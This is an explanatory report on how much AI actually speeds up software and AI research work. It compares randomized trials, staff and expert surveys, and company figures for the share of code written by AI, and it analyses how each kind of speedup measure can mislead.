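# Self-reported and measured AI speedups in software and research work

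## What is claimed, and what a speedup can mean

People in software and research now give much of their coding, and some of their analysis and writing, to AI systems, but there is no agreement on how much faster this makes their work. Anthropic's AI model Claude writes 90% of the company's code, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). Google's chief executive said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*. Yet Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, found that experienced developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI, though they believed it had made them faster.

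These figures do not contradict each other. The share of code is measured in lines and task time in hours, and the tools of late 2026 are much stronger than those of early 2025. People can easily restate both figures as "AI makes people X times faster", but that sentence has several meanings, and X can differ by nearly a factor of two between them even when everybody has the facts right.

The size of the effect matters most in AI R&D, the research and engineering by which companies build and improve AI systems. Ordinary technologies spread slowly because firms have to buy them, retrain staff and reorganise around them. AI that speeds up AI R&D could avoid that delay because its builders are among its first users, and each better model would help them make the next one sooner. Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that it is already delegating a growing share of AI development to AI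 systems, and Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, describe such systems as increasingly integral to research at the leading companies. Forethought, a research group, argues that if this feedback loop took hold, the first systems able to fully automate AI development could produce dramatically more advanced ones within months, even with a fixed amount of computing power. It is much harder to establish whether the loop has begun and how fast it is moving. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems and ran the 2025 trial, wrote in July that there were many credible claims of AI accelerating algorithmic progress, but that it was hard to tell by how much.

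### Tools, trials and guesses

A coding assistant suggests code while a developer types. Someone who writes the opening line of a function called add_two_numbers might see "return a + b" suggested, and can accept it or keep typing. A coding agent takes an instruction and carries it out over many steps, searching the existing code, editing files, running commands, and correcting itself when something fails. Because of this difference, a speedup measured with assistants in 2023 is weak evidence about agents in 2026. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) estimated the effects of assistants and agents separately across 718 firms.

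Comparing people who use an AI tool with people who don't is a poor way to measure its speedup, because keen users may be better programmers to begin with or may have work that suits AI. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the people or tasks in a study differ from those left out. A randomized trial removes much of the problem by assigning AI to people or tasks at random.

In Becker and colleagues' trial, which randomized tasks, each developer first listed real issues, such as bug reports and feature requests, from a software project they regularly worked on, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each issue, whether the developer could use AI. The developer did the work, submitted it as a pull request (a proposed change that another contributor usually reviews), and recorded the time. Because the same people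 worked under both conditions, differences in skill between developers could not be mistaken for an effect of AI. Developers who were allowed to use AI could still leave it alone if they expected it to be useless on an issue, so the trial measured the effect of having AI available, which is not quite the same as the effect of using it.

Developers defined their issues before the coin flip, so AI could not change what counted as one task. Some other experiments count pull requests or lines of code. Becker and colleagues point out that AI can raise both counts without making developers more productive, if they write wordier code or split the same work into smaller pieces.

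Chance still affects the results of a small trial, and researchers express this uncertainty with a confidence interval, a range of values around the estimate. They construct a 95% interval by a method that would capture the true value in 95 out of 100 repetitions of the experiment. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, compared how much code ten developers in the 2025 trial wrote per finished pull request with and without AI, and reports a wide interval of 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines when AI was available. The whole interval is above 1, so the developers probably did write more code with AI, but the data are consistent with an increase of anywhere from 22% to 157%. The interval reflects only chance, so it cannot show whether these developers resemble developers elsewhere or whether the tools resemble today's.

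A self-report, a person's own estimate of how much AI helped, requires a guess about work that never happened. A developer who finishes a feature in two hours with an agent can only guess how long it would have taken by hand, because nobody builds it again without AI. A randomized trial can't observe this for any single task either, but it can estimate it from the average time for tasks randomly assigned to the other condition. The perception gap is the difference between the speedup people report and the one researchers measure on the same work. METR (2026), which surveyed 349 technical workers in the spring, still thinks surveys are worth running because they are cheap and easy to run inside AI companies, but it warns that there are reasons to distrust answers to such questions.

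### From task times to speedups

Trials usually report a change in time, while companies and survey respondents talk about being so many times faster. The two scales are easy to confuse. Becker and colleagues define their result as the expected time with AI allowed, divided by the expected time without it, minus 1. A value of +19% means that tasks took 19% longer. They remark that calling this number a speedup or a slowdown is a mild abuse of language, because those words refer to rates. To get the rate, one inverts the time:

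speedup = 1 / (1 + change in time)

A speedup of 1 means no change. The developers took 19% longer on tasks with AI, so their speedup was 1/1.19, or 0.84 times their speed without it. They estimated afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20%, which would be a speedup of 1/0.80, or 1.25.

Cutting the time a task takes by 50% is a 2x speedup, cutting it by 80% is 5x, and cutting it by 90% is 10x. When the saving is large, an error of a few percentage points therefore changes the speedup a lot. Someone who thinks AI saved 95% of their time will report a 20x speedup, but if the true saving was 90%, the speedup was only 10x.

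Averaging speedups can also mislead. Suppose AI halves the time on one task and doubles it on another, and that both used to take an hour. The speedups are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, an apparent gain of 25%. But the two tasks together now take two and a half hours instead of two, so the overall speedup is 0.8. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem when they summarised the developers' forecasts by dividing one average time by the other instead of averaging the percentages for each task. Few survey respondents who answer "about three times" will have decided whether they mean an average of the speedups on each task or a ratio of average times.

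### Old tasks, new tasks and value

AI speeds up some tasks more than others, and people respond by changing which tasks they do. One can therefore measure the speedup on the tasks they used to do or on the tasks they do now, and better arithmetic does not settle which to choose. In May 2026 METR published a note that distinguishes three answers, which can differ widely.

Uplift on old tasks is the time a person's tasks take without AI divided by the time they take with it, for the tasks the person would have done if AI did not exist (METR suggests thinking of an average workday in 2021). Uplift on new tasks is the same ratio for the tasks the person chooses now that AI is available, including those that do not involve AI. Uplift in value is how much more valuable the person's total output is after they have rearranged their work, regardless of the time each task takes.

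In METR's example, a software engineer works an eight-hour day and writes four documents and four pull requests, each taking an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't change the time for a document. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, and now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

The old tasks, four documents and four pull requests, took eight hours and would now take six. That is 8/6, an uplift of 33%. The new tasks take eight hours with AI and would have taken twelve without it, so the uplift on new tasks is 12/8, or 50%. Uplift in value depends on what the output is worth. METR supposes that value is the square root of the number of documents times the number of pull requests, a formula under which a pile of one kind is worth little without the other. Value then rises from the square root of 16 to the square root of 32, which is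 an increase of about 41%. (These percentages are gains in speed or output. An uplift of 33% corresponds to a 25% cut in time.)

In a second version, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, while a document still takes an hour either way. Under the same value formula, the engineer still splits the eight-hour day evenly between the two kinds of task. Without AI, the engineer produces four documents and four fifths of a pull request in a day, which rises to four of each with AI. The old workload would take 4.8 hours with AI instead of eight, while the new one would take 24 hours without it.

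| | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes pull requests 2 times faster | +33% | +41% | +50% |
| AI makes pull requests 5 times faster | +67% | +124% | +200% |

The same engineer, using the same tool on the same day, is 1.67 times or 3 times as fast, depending on how speedup is defined. The gap between the two figures grows as tools become more powerful, so the choice of definition matters more for agents that can finish a project on their own than it did for the assistants of 2023.

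The order of the columns follows from the engineer's choices, as the first case shows. With AI, the engineer could have kept the old mix of work and used the two spare hours for more of it, producing five and a third documents and as many pull requests. That would have raised value by 33%, the same as the uplift on old tasks. The engineer preferred a different mix, which must be worth at least as much, so uplift in value cannot be lower than uplift on old tasks. Before AI, the new mix would have taken twelve hours, so the engineer could have done two thirds of it in a day but chose to produce four documents and four pull requests instead. Two thirds of today's output must therefore be worth no more than the old output, so value has risen by at most 50%.

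*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) gives the general version and traces it to the economics of price indices, where the same puzzle comes up when prices change and shoppers change what they buy. Statisticians can price the old basket of goods or the new one, and under suitable conditions the true change in the cost of living lies between the two results. Here, hours take the place of prices. The proof assumes that a person divides their time to get the most value from it, and that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much.

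How far value rises within the bounds depends on how well one kind of work can substitute for another. If documents and pull requests were useful only in pairs, the engineer in the first case would produce five and a third of each a day, and all three measures would equal 33%. If they were interchangeable, the engineer would stop writing documents and produce sixteen pull requests a day. Value and the speed on new tasks would then both double, while uplift on old tasks stayed at 33%. *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026) works through such cases for tasks that initially take a tenth of a person's time. Making those tasks five times faster raises total output by 8.7% if the person's tasks are strict complements and by 400% if they are perfect substitutes.

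### Work that is worth doing only because it is cheap

The gap between speed and value is widest for tasks that a person would never have done without AI. METR calls these Cadillac tasks, as if AI had cut the price of a luxury car to that of an ordinary one without making all cars cheaper. One of the two economists behind *Formal Uplift* began building personal apps with a coding agent once a model could produce a working application in one go. Earlier tools had also saved time, but not enough to make the apps worth building. Cutting months of work to minutes felt like a huge gain, but he had built almost no personal software before, which is evidence that the apps were worth little relative to the time they would have taken. Cunningham and Whitfill show that in such cases, uplift on new tasks can overstate the gain in value by any factor.

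Cunningham offers an analogy in which someone discovers how to turn lead into gold, and gold becomes 99% cheaper. A person who never bought gold saves nothing on their old purchases. If they now spend 1% of their income on gold things, those things would have cost their whole income at the old price, so judging by their new purchases, it looks as if their income has doubled. Neither number is a good measure of how much better off they are.

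At work the effect can be large even when such tasks take up little of the week. METR imagines an academic who spends a tenth of the working week having AI build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. The week then contains 0.9 + (0.1 × 30) = 3.9 weeks of work at the old pace. But the academic may not be almost four times as productive, because the website may hardly matter to the research.

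People's choices put rough limits on the value of the tasks they take up. Kwa reasons that people who take up a marginal task when AI makes it 25 times faster must consider an hour spent on it at least as good as an hour of their ordinary work. The amount of the task that once took an hour is therefore worth at least a twenty-fifth of an ordinary hour. It is also worth less than a whole ordinary hour, or they would have been doing it already. By the same reasoning, the academic's website raised the value of the week by a factor between 1 and 3.9. Narrowing that very wide range would require knowing what the website is for. Kwa's examples from METR suggest the lower end. One is a tool that draws the dependencies between all the tasks in a project, and another is a complete redoing of a project's statistics for a single sanity check.

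When people are asked how much longer their work would take without AI, they may think of the work they would be doing in a world without AI or of the work they are doing now. METR guesses that respondents to Anthropic's staff surveys may be thinking of their current work, in which case their answers would measure uplift on new tasks and overstate the gain. METR therefore asked its own respondents about value and speed separately.

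Estimates from usage data have a related weakness. Tamkin and McCrory estimate that the Claude chatbot raises productivity by roughly 17%, based on people using Claude for about 11% of work and saving 80% of the time on the requests examined. METR thinks this estimate is probably too high, even though the 11% comes from a standard catalogue of what occupations involved before AI, which suggests that the calculation covers old tasks and should, if anything, be too low. Such a catalogue lists translating documents as a single task, but the paragraphs people now paste into a chatbot may differ from those translators used to work on. Translation may well be five times faster for the pasted paragraphs, but the time saved on the translators' earlier work could be much smaller.

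Changes in which tasks people choose can also affect trials. As far as METR could tell, people in the 2025 trial did not change which tasks they did in response to AI, so the three kinds of uplift should have been similar. METR (2026) reported in February that, by the time of its next trial, some developers said they attempted different types of task with agents, which played to AI's strengths. Time saved on those tasks may no longer correspond to a gain in value.

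### When the ranking fails

All of this assumes that people know how much AI helps them and arrange their work accordingly. The 2025 trial is a reason to doubt this, since developers divide their time according to the speedup they perceive. In a variant of METR's example, AI slows pull requests to an hour and a quarter each, but the engineer believes it speeds them up and moves two hours a day from documents to pull requests. The engineer now produces two documents and 4.8 pull requests a day. The speedup is 8/9, or 0.89, on old tasks and 0.85 on new tasks. By the square-root formula, value falls to 0.77 of what it was. The speedup on old tasks is now larger than the speedup on new tasks, and the change in value, which should lie between them, is below both.

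This can also happen without error. METR adds that people may accept a loss from using AI on a task today because they expect to get better at it and gain later, and that a manager cannot easily give staff the right incentives to maximise their output. There is also no natural way to divide work into tasks. Kwa mentions company policy, convenience and fun, since writing code with AI is often more enjoyable than coding used to be and people may do more of it than their research needs. The ranking is a reasonable default for experienced users who get honest feedback about their work, but it is unclear how many AI users fit that description.

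### The speedup of a whole company

An AI company is interested in what AI does for its staff as a whole, and "productivity" has several more meanings at that level. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, listed four of them after Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity uplift without making clear what it meant. His post, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, defines each with a thought experiment.

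Serial labor acceleration is how many times faster all of a company's staff would have to do everything, including thinking and meetings, for the company to do as well without AI as it does with it. This comes close to uplift in value for the whole company, because it compares what the staff achieve and lets them choose different work with and without AI. However, it measures only labor. AI research also uses computing power, so a fivefold acceleration of the staff need not make the research go five times faster.

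The definition depends partly on which AI systems the imaginary fast employees can use. In an earlier post, *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, Greenblatt let them keep the systems that were public in January 2023. In the newer post, they have either no AI or only what existed in 2020. A commenter on the earlier post noted that companies use AI models to generate and grade training data for other models, in quantities that no human staff could produce at any speed. This raised the question of whether an old model that made such training possible counts as having doubled the company's labor. Greenblatt replied that he meant only the kind of work that employees might do or would typically do, and conceded that this made the definition less precise.

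Parallel labor acceleration compares the benefit of AI to having more staff, rather than faster staff. In this comparison, the company gives up AI and grows by a factor of X, with new people who have the same range of skills and already know the company. Greenblatt considers X times as many staff much less useful than staff who work X times faster. Ten times as many researchers must coordinate, may have the same ideas, and still have to finish one step before starting the next. Under one plausible penalty, they would achieve as much as the original staff working 10^0.4, or about 2.5, times faster. Someone who says AI is "like having ten more of me" is therefore making a smaller claim than someone who says it makes them ten times faster.

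In a third thought experiment, the company repeats last week's work without AI. Greenblatt calls the resulting slowdown "current work acceleration." It is the company's uplift on new tasks, and it has the same bias, since last week's work includes tasks people did only because AI made them quick. A company where this figure is 4 could have a serial labor acceleration well below 4.

The last item on the list, the share of work done by AI, is the one companies publish most readily. Anthropic's figures vary with how Claude's role is defined. *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's model research and development, meaning that it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision, and that about 90% of the work involves "collaboration" with it. The figure of more than 80% that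 Fortune (2026) gave in June covers only merged code, which is code accepted into the company's shared codebase, so it excludes scripts that researchers run once and throw away.

AI doing 90% of the work makes people ten times as fast only if that 90% is a share of their hours and they spend no time requesting and checking it. Suppose a researcher spends half the day coding, the proportion Kwa assumes for Anthropic. If AI wrote 90% of the code and needed no attention, the researcher could finish the same work in 55% of the time, a speedup of 1.8. Automating all the coding would raise the speedup to 2. If an engineer writes the same code as before and an agent adds nine unneeded lines for each of the engineer's, the AI share is also 90%, but the engineer saves no time on the old tasks.

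## Company figures for code and research done by AI

The 90% figure began as a forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In March 2025 he told an interviewer that he expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and that it might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months. He added that programmers would still have to specify what an application should do and make the overall design decisions. Anthropic later wrote that Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code had been in the low single digits until the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

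The six months in Amodei's forecast ended in September 2025. That month he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. A few weeks later, he recalled the forecast in a conversation with Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, and said that within Anthropic and several companies it worked with, "that is absolutely true." Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic. Amodei answered that this was the case on many teams, but not uniformly. Journalists mostly reported his initial "absolutely true" answer.

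Greenblatt collected and checked these remarks in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* He concluded that AI wrote around 90% of merged lines on a minority of teams and something like 50% across the company. He thought the share was probably closer to 90% if one counted every line that was at all useful, including single-use scripts. He relied on Amodei's statements and private conversations with Anthropic employees, so the 50% figure is an informed estimate rather than a measurement. He expected Amodei's forecast to come true nine to fifteen months after Amodei made it, between December 2025 and June 2026.

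Anthropic's published figures suggest that even this was a little early. In May 2026, fourteen months after the forecast, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged. In September it wrote over 90% of contributions to the company's code, according to the amended share prospectus that Europa Press quotes. The forecast therefore came true at Anthropic, perhaps a year after the end of Amodei's range. The delay may have been somewhat shorter, since "more than 80%" in May could mean a share close to 90%.

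If Amodei meant software in general, he was much further off. In *Claude Code is the Inflection Point*, O'Laughlin, Eliahou Ontiveros and Nanos (2026) estimated in February that Claude Code was writing 4% of public commits (saved batches of changes) on GitHub, the website where much of the world's software is developed, and expected more than 20% by the end of the year. These figures cover only one company's tool and only public projects, so the share for all AI tools was higher, but reaching 90% would have required a share more than twenty times as large.

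### What goes into the count

The share of code written by AI depends on which code is counted. AI models write huge amounts of code as exercises during their own training, and companies also use them to generate training data that contains code. Counting all of this would make the human share at an AI company negligible. Greenblatt excluded it and counted only the kind of code that human employees write or might have written, provided it ended up in a codebase that colleagues use.

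His rule counts code even if nobody would have bothered to write it without AI. His example is quick web interfaces for viewing experiment results, which staff occasionally built by hand and now have AI build far more often. The AI share can therefore rise a good deal without AI taking over any of the code people used to write.

One-off scripts explain much of the disagreement about Anthropic's numbers. The company's leaders had publicly estimated that Claude wrote 90% or more of its code, which Anthropic explains in a footnote included scripts and experimental code. The figure of more than 80% covers only lines merged to production. It is hard to say which measure is better. A researcher may write a script to plot the results of one experiment and never open it again, but the plot may have been the point of the day's work. Merged code has the advantage of leaving a record and having been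 reviewed by a person or a program.

Companies must also decide who wrote each line. Anthropic considers its 80% conservative because its attribution system misses some of the lines Claude wrote, and because some of the lines not attributed to Claude weren't typed by a person either, such as files generated by conventional software. Suppose engineers merge 1,000 lines and the company attributes 800 to Claude. If conventional software generated 100 of the others and the company missed 20 that Claude wrote, people typed only 80. Claude then wrote 820 of the 900 lines composed by a person or an AI, so the company could truthfully report either 80% or 91% for the same code.

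Attribution can also give Claude too much credit. An engineer may describe a change so precisely that Claude does little more than type it, or may rewrite half of a function that Claude drafted. Counting lines is not a good way to divide the credit, and it captures less of what engineers contribute as they direct more and type less.

Companies' shares are hard to compare for the same reasons. Google's figure of 75% in April 2026 was for new code, which excludes the large amount of code its engineers wrote in earlier years. Anthropic's May figure of 80% was for lines merged to production that month. Unless both companies count generated files, scripts and edited suggestions in the same way, the difference between 75% and 80% isn't evidence that Anthropic has automated more of its programming. Press coverage can also change the denominator. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit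 par Claude* (2026), which reports on the first version of the prospectus, refers in its headline to Claude's own code, whereas the amended prospectus refers to contributions to the whole company's code.

### Code per engineer

Anthropic's share is already close to the 100% limit, but the amount of code per engineer has no such limit. In its June 2026 essay, Anthropic reported that its engineers were producing eight times as much code as before. The essay gives the baseline as 2021–2025 near the top but as 2024 further down, where it also says that lines merged per engineer per day stayed constant from 2021 to 2024 before they began to climb. Kwa takes the baseline to be 2021–2024.

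Output was flat from 2021 to 2024, so comparing with 2024 alone gives the same result as comparing with the average of all four years. Including 2025 would change the result. If code per engineer had doubled in 2025, the five-year average would be 1.2 times the 2024 level, and eight times that average would be 9.6 times the 2024 level. Most likely, "2021–2025" is loose wording for the period up to the start of 2025.

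The prospectus gives a much larger multiple for the third quarter of 2026, when engineers contributed on average more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. The multiple took more than a year to rise from 1 to 8, and then apparently a single quarter to rise from 8 to 45.

Some of this jump may come from a change of measure. The June figure is for the "typical engineer" and counts merged lines. Europa Press, writing in Spanish, describes the later figure as an average volume of code contributed to the codebase. If "typical" means the median engineer, the two could differ widely. For example, suppose ten engineers all wrote the same amount in 2024. If nine now produce 10 times as much and the tenth, who runs a large group of agents day and night, produces 360 times as much, the average is 45 times the old level, while the typical engineer is at 10. "Contributed" may also be broader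 than "merged". Extrapolating a trend from 8 and 45 would therefore be unwise.

A large real increase is still plausible. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report carried by KSL. That many agents can produce far more code than their users could type or follow closely. An engineer who merged 100 lines a day in 2024 and now merges 45 times as many would be responsible for 4,500 lines a day, or more than nine for every minute of an eight-hour day. People cannot be reading most of that code carefully. In June, Anthropic wrote that human review had become a bottleneck and that an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they can be merged.

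Anthropic acknowledges that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and it calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain." It says it does not reward staff for the number of lines they write, which removes one reason to pad code, but an AI system can write wordy code without any such reward. If AI made Anthropic's code 1.22 to 2.57 times as long, the range Kwa reports for the 2025 trial, eight times as many lines would amount to about three to seven times as many pull requests. This is only a rough indication, because the developers in that trial used older tools on other projects.

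Anthropic judges the quality of Claude's code largely by the opinion of its staff. Many believe that the code was worse than human code at the company in late 2025 and roughly as good by June 2026, though Anthropic says there is no full consensus. The company also analysed past incidents on its claude.ai website and found that an automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them. This is a good result for the reviewer, but the bugs it would have missed are a reason for caution when the volume of code is growing so fast.

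The increase in code extends beyond AI companies. Anthropic notes that GitHub received about one billion commits in 2025 and that by mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, a pace of roughly 14 billion a year. Programmers are very unlikely to have become fourteen times as productive in a year, and nobody seems to be claiming that they have.

### What cheap code does to the figures

A hypothetical example shows how these measures can rise faster than useful output. In 2024 an engineer writes 100 lines of code a day, each worth one point to the company. Two years later the engineer still writes 100 such lines a day, and Claude adds 900. Fifty of Claude's lines are also worth one point each. The other 850 go into dashboards, extra tests and small conveniences, and are worth a fiftieth of a point each. The day's code is now worth 100 + 50 + 17 = 167 points. In a later quarter, Claude writes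 three times as much of the low-value code and nothing else changes.

| | Lines a day | AI share of lines | Code per engineer, relative to 2024 | Value, relative to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100 | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| Claude adds 900 lines | 1,000 | 90% | 10 | 1.67 |
| Claude triples the cheap code | 2,700 | 96% | 27 | 2.01 |

In the last step, code per engineer almost triples, but value rises by only a fifth. If all of Claude's first 900 lines had been as useful as the engineer's, the share would still have been 90%, but the output would have been ten times as valuable.

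The AI share of code can also understate what AI contributes. If an engineer gives Claude the harder half of the code, the AI share is 50%, even though that half may previously have taken most of the day. Some of the most useful changes to software delete lines, which a count of added lines leaves out.

Greenblatt guessed in late 2025 that even if AI did write 90% of Anthropic's code, engineers would be less than twice as productive. A commenter on Redwood Research's post objected that this could be true of merged code only if its quality had collapsed. The commenter argued that good organisations hold developers responsible for the code they submit, even if AI wrote it, and would have been surprised by less than a fourfold gain.

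The objection is reasonable for bad code, but careful review does not keep out code that works well and matters little. Anthropic's own essay gives an example from April 2026, when Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors in its programming interface a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a human would have needed four years. Anthropic presents this as work that would not have happened without Claude, so the fixes added to the count of lines without saving anyone four years of work. For an engineer who spends half the day coding, a fourfold gain would require AI to help with much more than code.

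Greenblatt also guessed low because staff at an AI company may use AI for more of their code than is efficient, either to learn how to work with it or to test their employer's product. *How much more software do we really need?* quotes Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, who said it was very hard to connect statistics on AI use with, for instance, 25% more useful features for customers. According to the same article, Salesforce began to redesign its targets for employees to measure real output instead of AI input. Where a company sets targets for using AI, its AI share partly reflects how well employees comply.

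### The share of research that Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing an estimate that covers all of AI research and development, not only code. It estimated that Claude "led" 26% of this work in August, meaning Claude could complete most of a task under supervision. KSL reports that Claude did not operate fully autonomously in any part of the work that Anthropic measured. The scale comes from Epoch AI, an independent non-profit that tracks AI progress.

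Anthropic's own models produced the ratings, according to the company's September post on measuring the pace of AI development. A model can rate far more work than a panel of researchers could, and it can apply the same instructions every month. However, it may miss what people contributed outside the written record, such as a conversation in which two colleagues decided what to try. It may also count a task as finished because its summary sounds confident. Anthropic similarly uses Claude to judge whether an agent in a coding session clearly succeeded without needing correction. By that test, agents succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended problems in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Human ratings of a random sample of the same tasks would show how far to trust such judgments.

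The share that Claude leads grew at least 25-fold in about half a year. Anthropic's post put it at under 1% in February, and Reuters gives 1% for March. The growth is still real if the raters are too generous by a constant factor, but a measure with a threshold can rise sharply when the underlying ability improves gradually. If Claude could do 45% of a typical task in February and 55% in August, a rule that required "most" of the task would count almost nothing in February and a great deal in August, though the researchers' working day might have changed much less.

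A share of 26% also does not imply a large speedup. Even if the tasks Claude led had once taken 26% of staff time and now took none, the speedup would be only 1/0.74, or about 1.35. Claude's help with the remaining tasks would add to that speedup, but this estimate does not include it. Claude's share can also grow through work that nobody would otherwise have done, such as the 800 fixes.

### Commercial incentives and legal liability

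Anthropic published most of these numbers while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. On 1 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, the document that describes a company to US regulators and investors before an offering. The essay with the 80% share and the eightfold increase appeared within days. Anthropic (2026) filed the statement publicly on 26 October and an amended version on 2 November.

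High figures advertise Claude as a tool for programmers and support the case for investing in Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the core business plan in the filing as having AI improve AI, and Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if this fails. An investor who accepts that plan will see AI writing 90% of code as a sign that it is working. Amodei also had a personal stake in the number because he had forecast it in public, and Greenblatt cites this as a reason to discount his off-the-cuff remarks about it.

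In his 2025 post, Greenblatt asked Anthropic to state in an official publication what share of its code AI wrote and exactly what that figure counted, because companies have more safeguards against error in such documents than in interviews. The June essay largely met this request by specifying merged lines as its unit and disclosing the gaps in attribution, which Amodei had not done in his remarks.

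Under Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue the company if its registration statement, when it took effect, contained a false claim about something material (something a reasonable investor would consider important) or was misleading because of an omission. They don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive them. Anthropic's lawyers therefore have a strong reason to check that the company's records support the figures "over 90%" and "more than 45 times".

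The protection is weaker than it may sound, though. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) had not taken effect when the company filed it, and its cover states that the information is incomplete and may change. The cover also states that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not passed judgment on the document's accuracy, and that claiming otherwise is a criminal offence. More importantly, liability deters false statements but does little to make a company choose the most informative measure. "Code contributed per engineer" can be accurate and still be a poor guide to how much faster the work is going. An investor would have difficulty suing over the difference, since Anthropic does not present the figure as a speedup.

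It is therefore reasonable to believe the code figures as worded but infer little from them about speed. Anthropic seems to distinguish between the two. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company wrote in its August 2026 risk report that Claude produced a "large majority" of its merged production code and that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the research was going twice as fast as it would without AI. It published the report halfway through the quarter in which its engineers contributed 45 times as much code as in 2024.

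## What developers and researchers say AI does for them

Several organisations have asked developers and researchers how much faster they work with AI, because counts of code do not show this. Respondents can allow for things that a count leaves out, such as time spent repairing the code and whether anybody needed it. In the spring of 2026, their typical answers ranged from 1.4 times to about 4 times, depending on the group and the wording of the question.

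### METR's survey of 349 technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 people, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. On average, they had programmed for 12 years but had used coding agents for seven months. Half of them regularly used Claude Code.

METR recruited these participants through GitHub, university and conference directories, the social network X, and its own staff and their contacts. Only about 2% of the people it e-mailed answered. People who have thought a lot about AI, or have unusual opinions about it, are probably more likely to complete a long questionnaire. METR paid about 70% of the participants an average of $200, which may have attracted some people with no special interest in the subject, but the sample is still far from random.

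METR asked about speed, meaning how much longer tasks would take without AI, and the median answer was 3 times. Three other questions were about value, which METR defined as whatever the respondents, their team or their leadership would find valuable. For example, METR asked how many months people would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The medians for the three value questions were between 1.4 and 2. METR had predicted that the value estimates would be lower than the speed estimate, and was surprised that the gap was not larger.

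METR wrote two of its value questions so that their answers should match. For example, someone who thinks last month's work would have taken two months without AI should also think that about half its value depended on AI. The answers differed noticeably. METR had also expected people to name more copies than months, since several people working side by side lose time coordinating, but the answers did not clearly show this. Respondents apparently did not make such fine distinctions. The range matters because AI accounts for 29% of the value of someone's output at a multiplier of 1.4, and half at a multiplier of 2.

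METR gave each response points for contradictions and impossible answers, then removed the ten with the most points from the original 359. About two thirds of respondents triggered at least one warning, most often because the way they divided their working time could not add up. Making the filter stricter or looser barely changes the medians for value but can shift the median for speed.

METR also asked one of the value questions about the past and the future. The median respondent put the gain at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times in March 2027. METR notes that 1.3 is close to what the developers in its 2025 trial believed at the time. People therefore seem to remember their earlier estimates fairly well, but the developers in the trial were actually slower with AI.

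METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR weakly favours the explanation that its staff know about the 2025 trial and correct their estimates towards the truth. They may instead be overcorrecting, or their work may offer fewer chances to benefit from AI. If METR's preferred explanation is right, other respondents would probably also lower their estimates after thinking about the question for longer. If the staff are overcorrecting, the answers depend on what respondents happen to have read, which is also a reason to doubt the estimates.

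### Extreme answers and hypothetical salaries

METR looked closely at the seven respondents who reported a gain of tenfold or more on at least two of the value questions. Two had public work METR could inspect, and it is confident that both overstated their gain, or at least that the much more valuable work was not publicly visible. Two others described their agents in ways that did not fit METR's sense of what agents can do. One did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR suspects this increased the speed or amount of output more than its value. The remaining two had written too little for METR to judge.

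These seven people are 2% of the sample, and removing them would hardly change the medians. The more ordinary answers of two or three times determine the medians, but METR did not examine those in the same detail.

As a check on the reported gains, METR also asked how much salary people would give up to keep their AI tools for one month. The median answer was 29%. METR considers this broadly consistent with the other answers but calls the evidence weak. It had Claude Opus 4.6 guess each person's base pay from their employer and location, and the answers varied widely, with some people offering more than their entire estimated pay. Employees whose output doubles also don't usually earn twice as much, because the employer gets most of the benefit, so even an honest answer about salary may be a poor measure of the value of the work.

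### Anthropic's surveys of its staff

Reports from Anthropic's employees are more directly relevant to how much AI speeds up AI R&D. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025. On average, they said that they used Claude in 59% of their work and that it raised their productivity by 50%. They put the figures for a year earlier at 28% and 20%. About one in seven said that Claude had more than doubled their productivity.

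They also estimated that 27% of their work with Claude, or about 16% of all their work, would not have happened without it. This included tedious documentation and testing, as well as nice-to-have tools such as interactive dashboards. For most kinds of task, respondents reported spending slightly less time and producing considerably more. Some spent much longer on tasks when they used Claude, often because they had to clean up its code or understand code they had not written.

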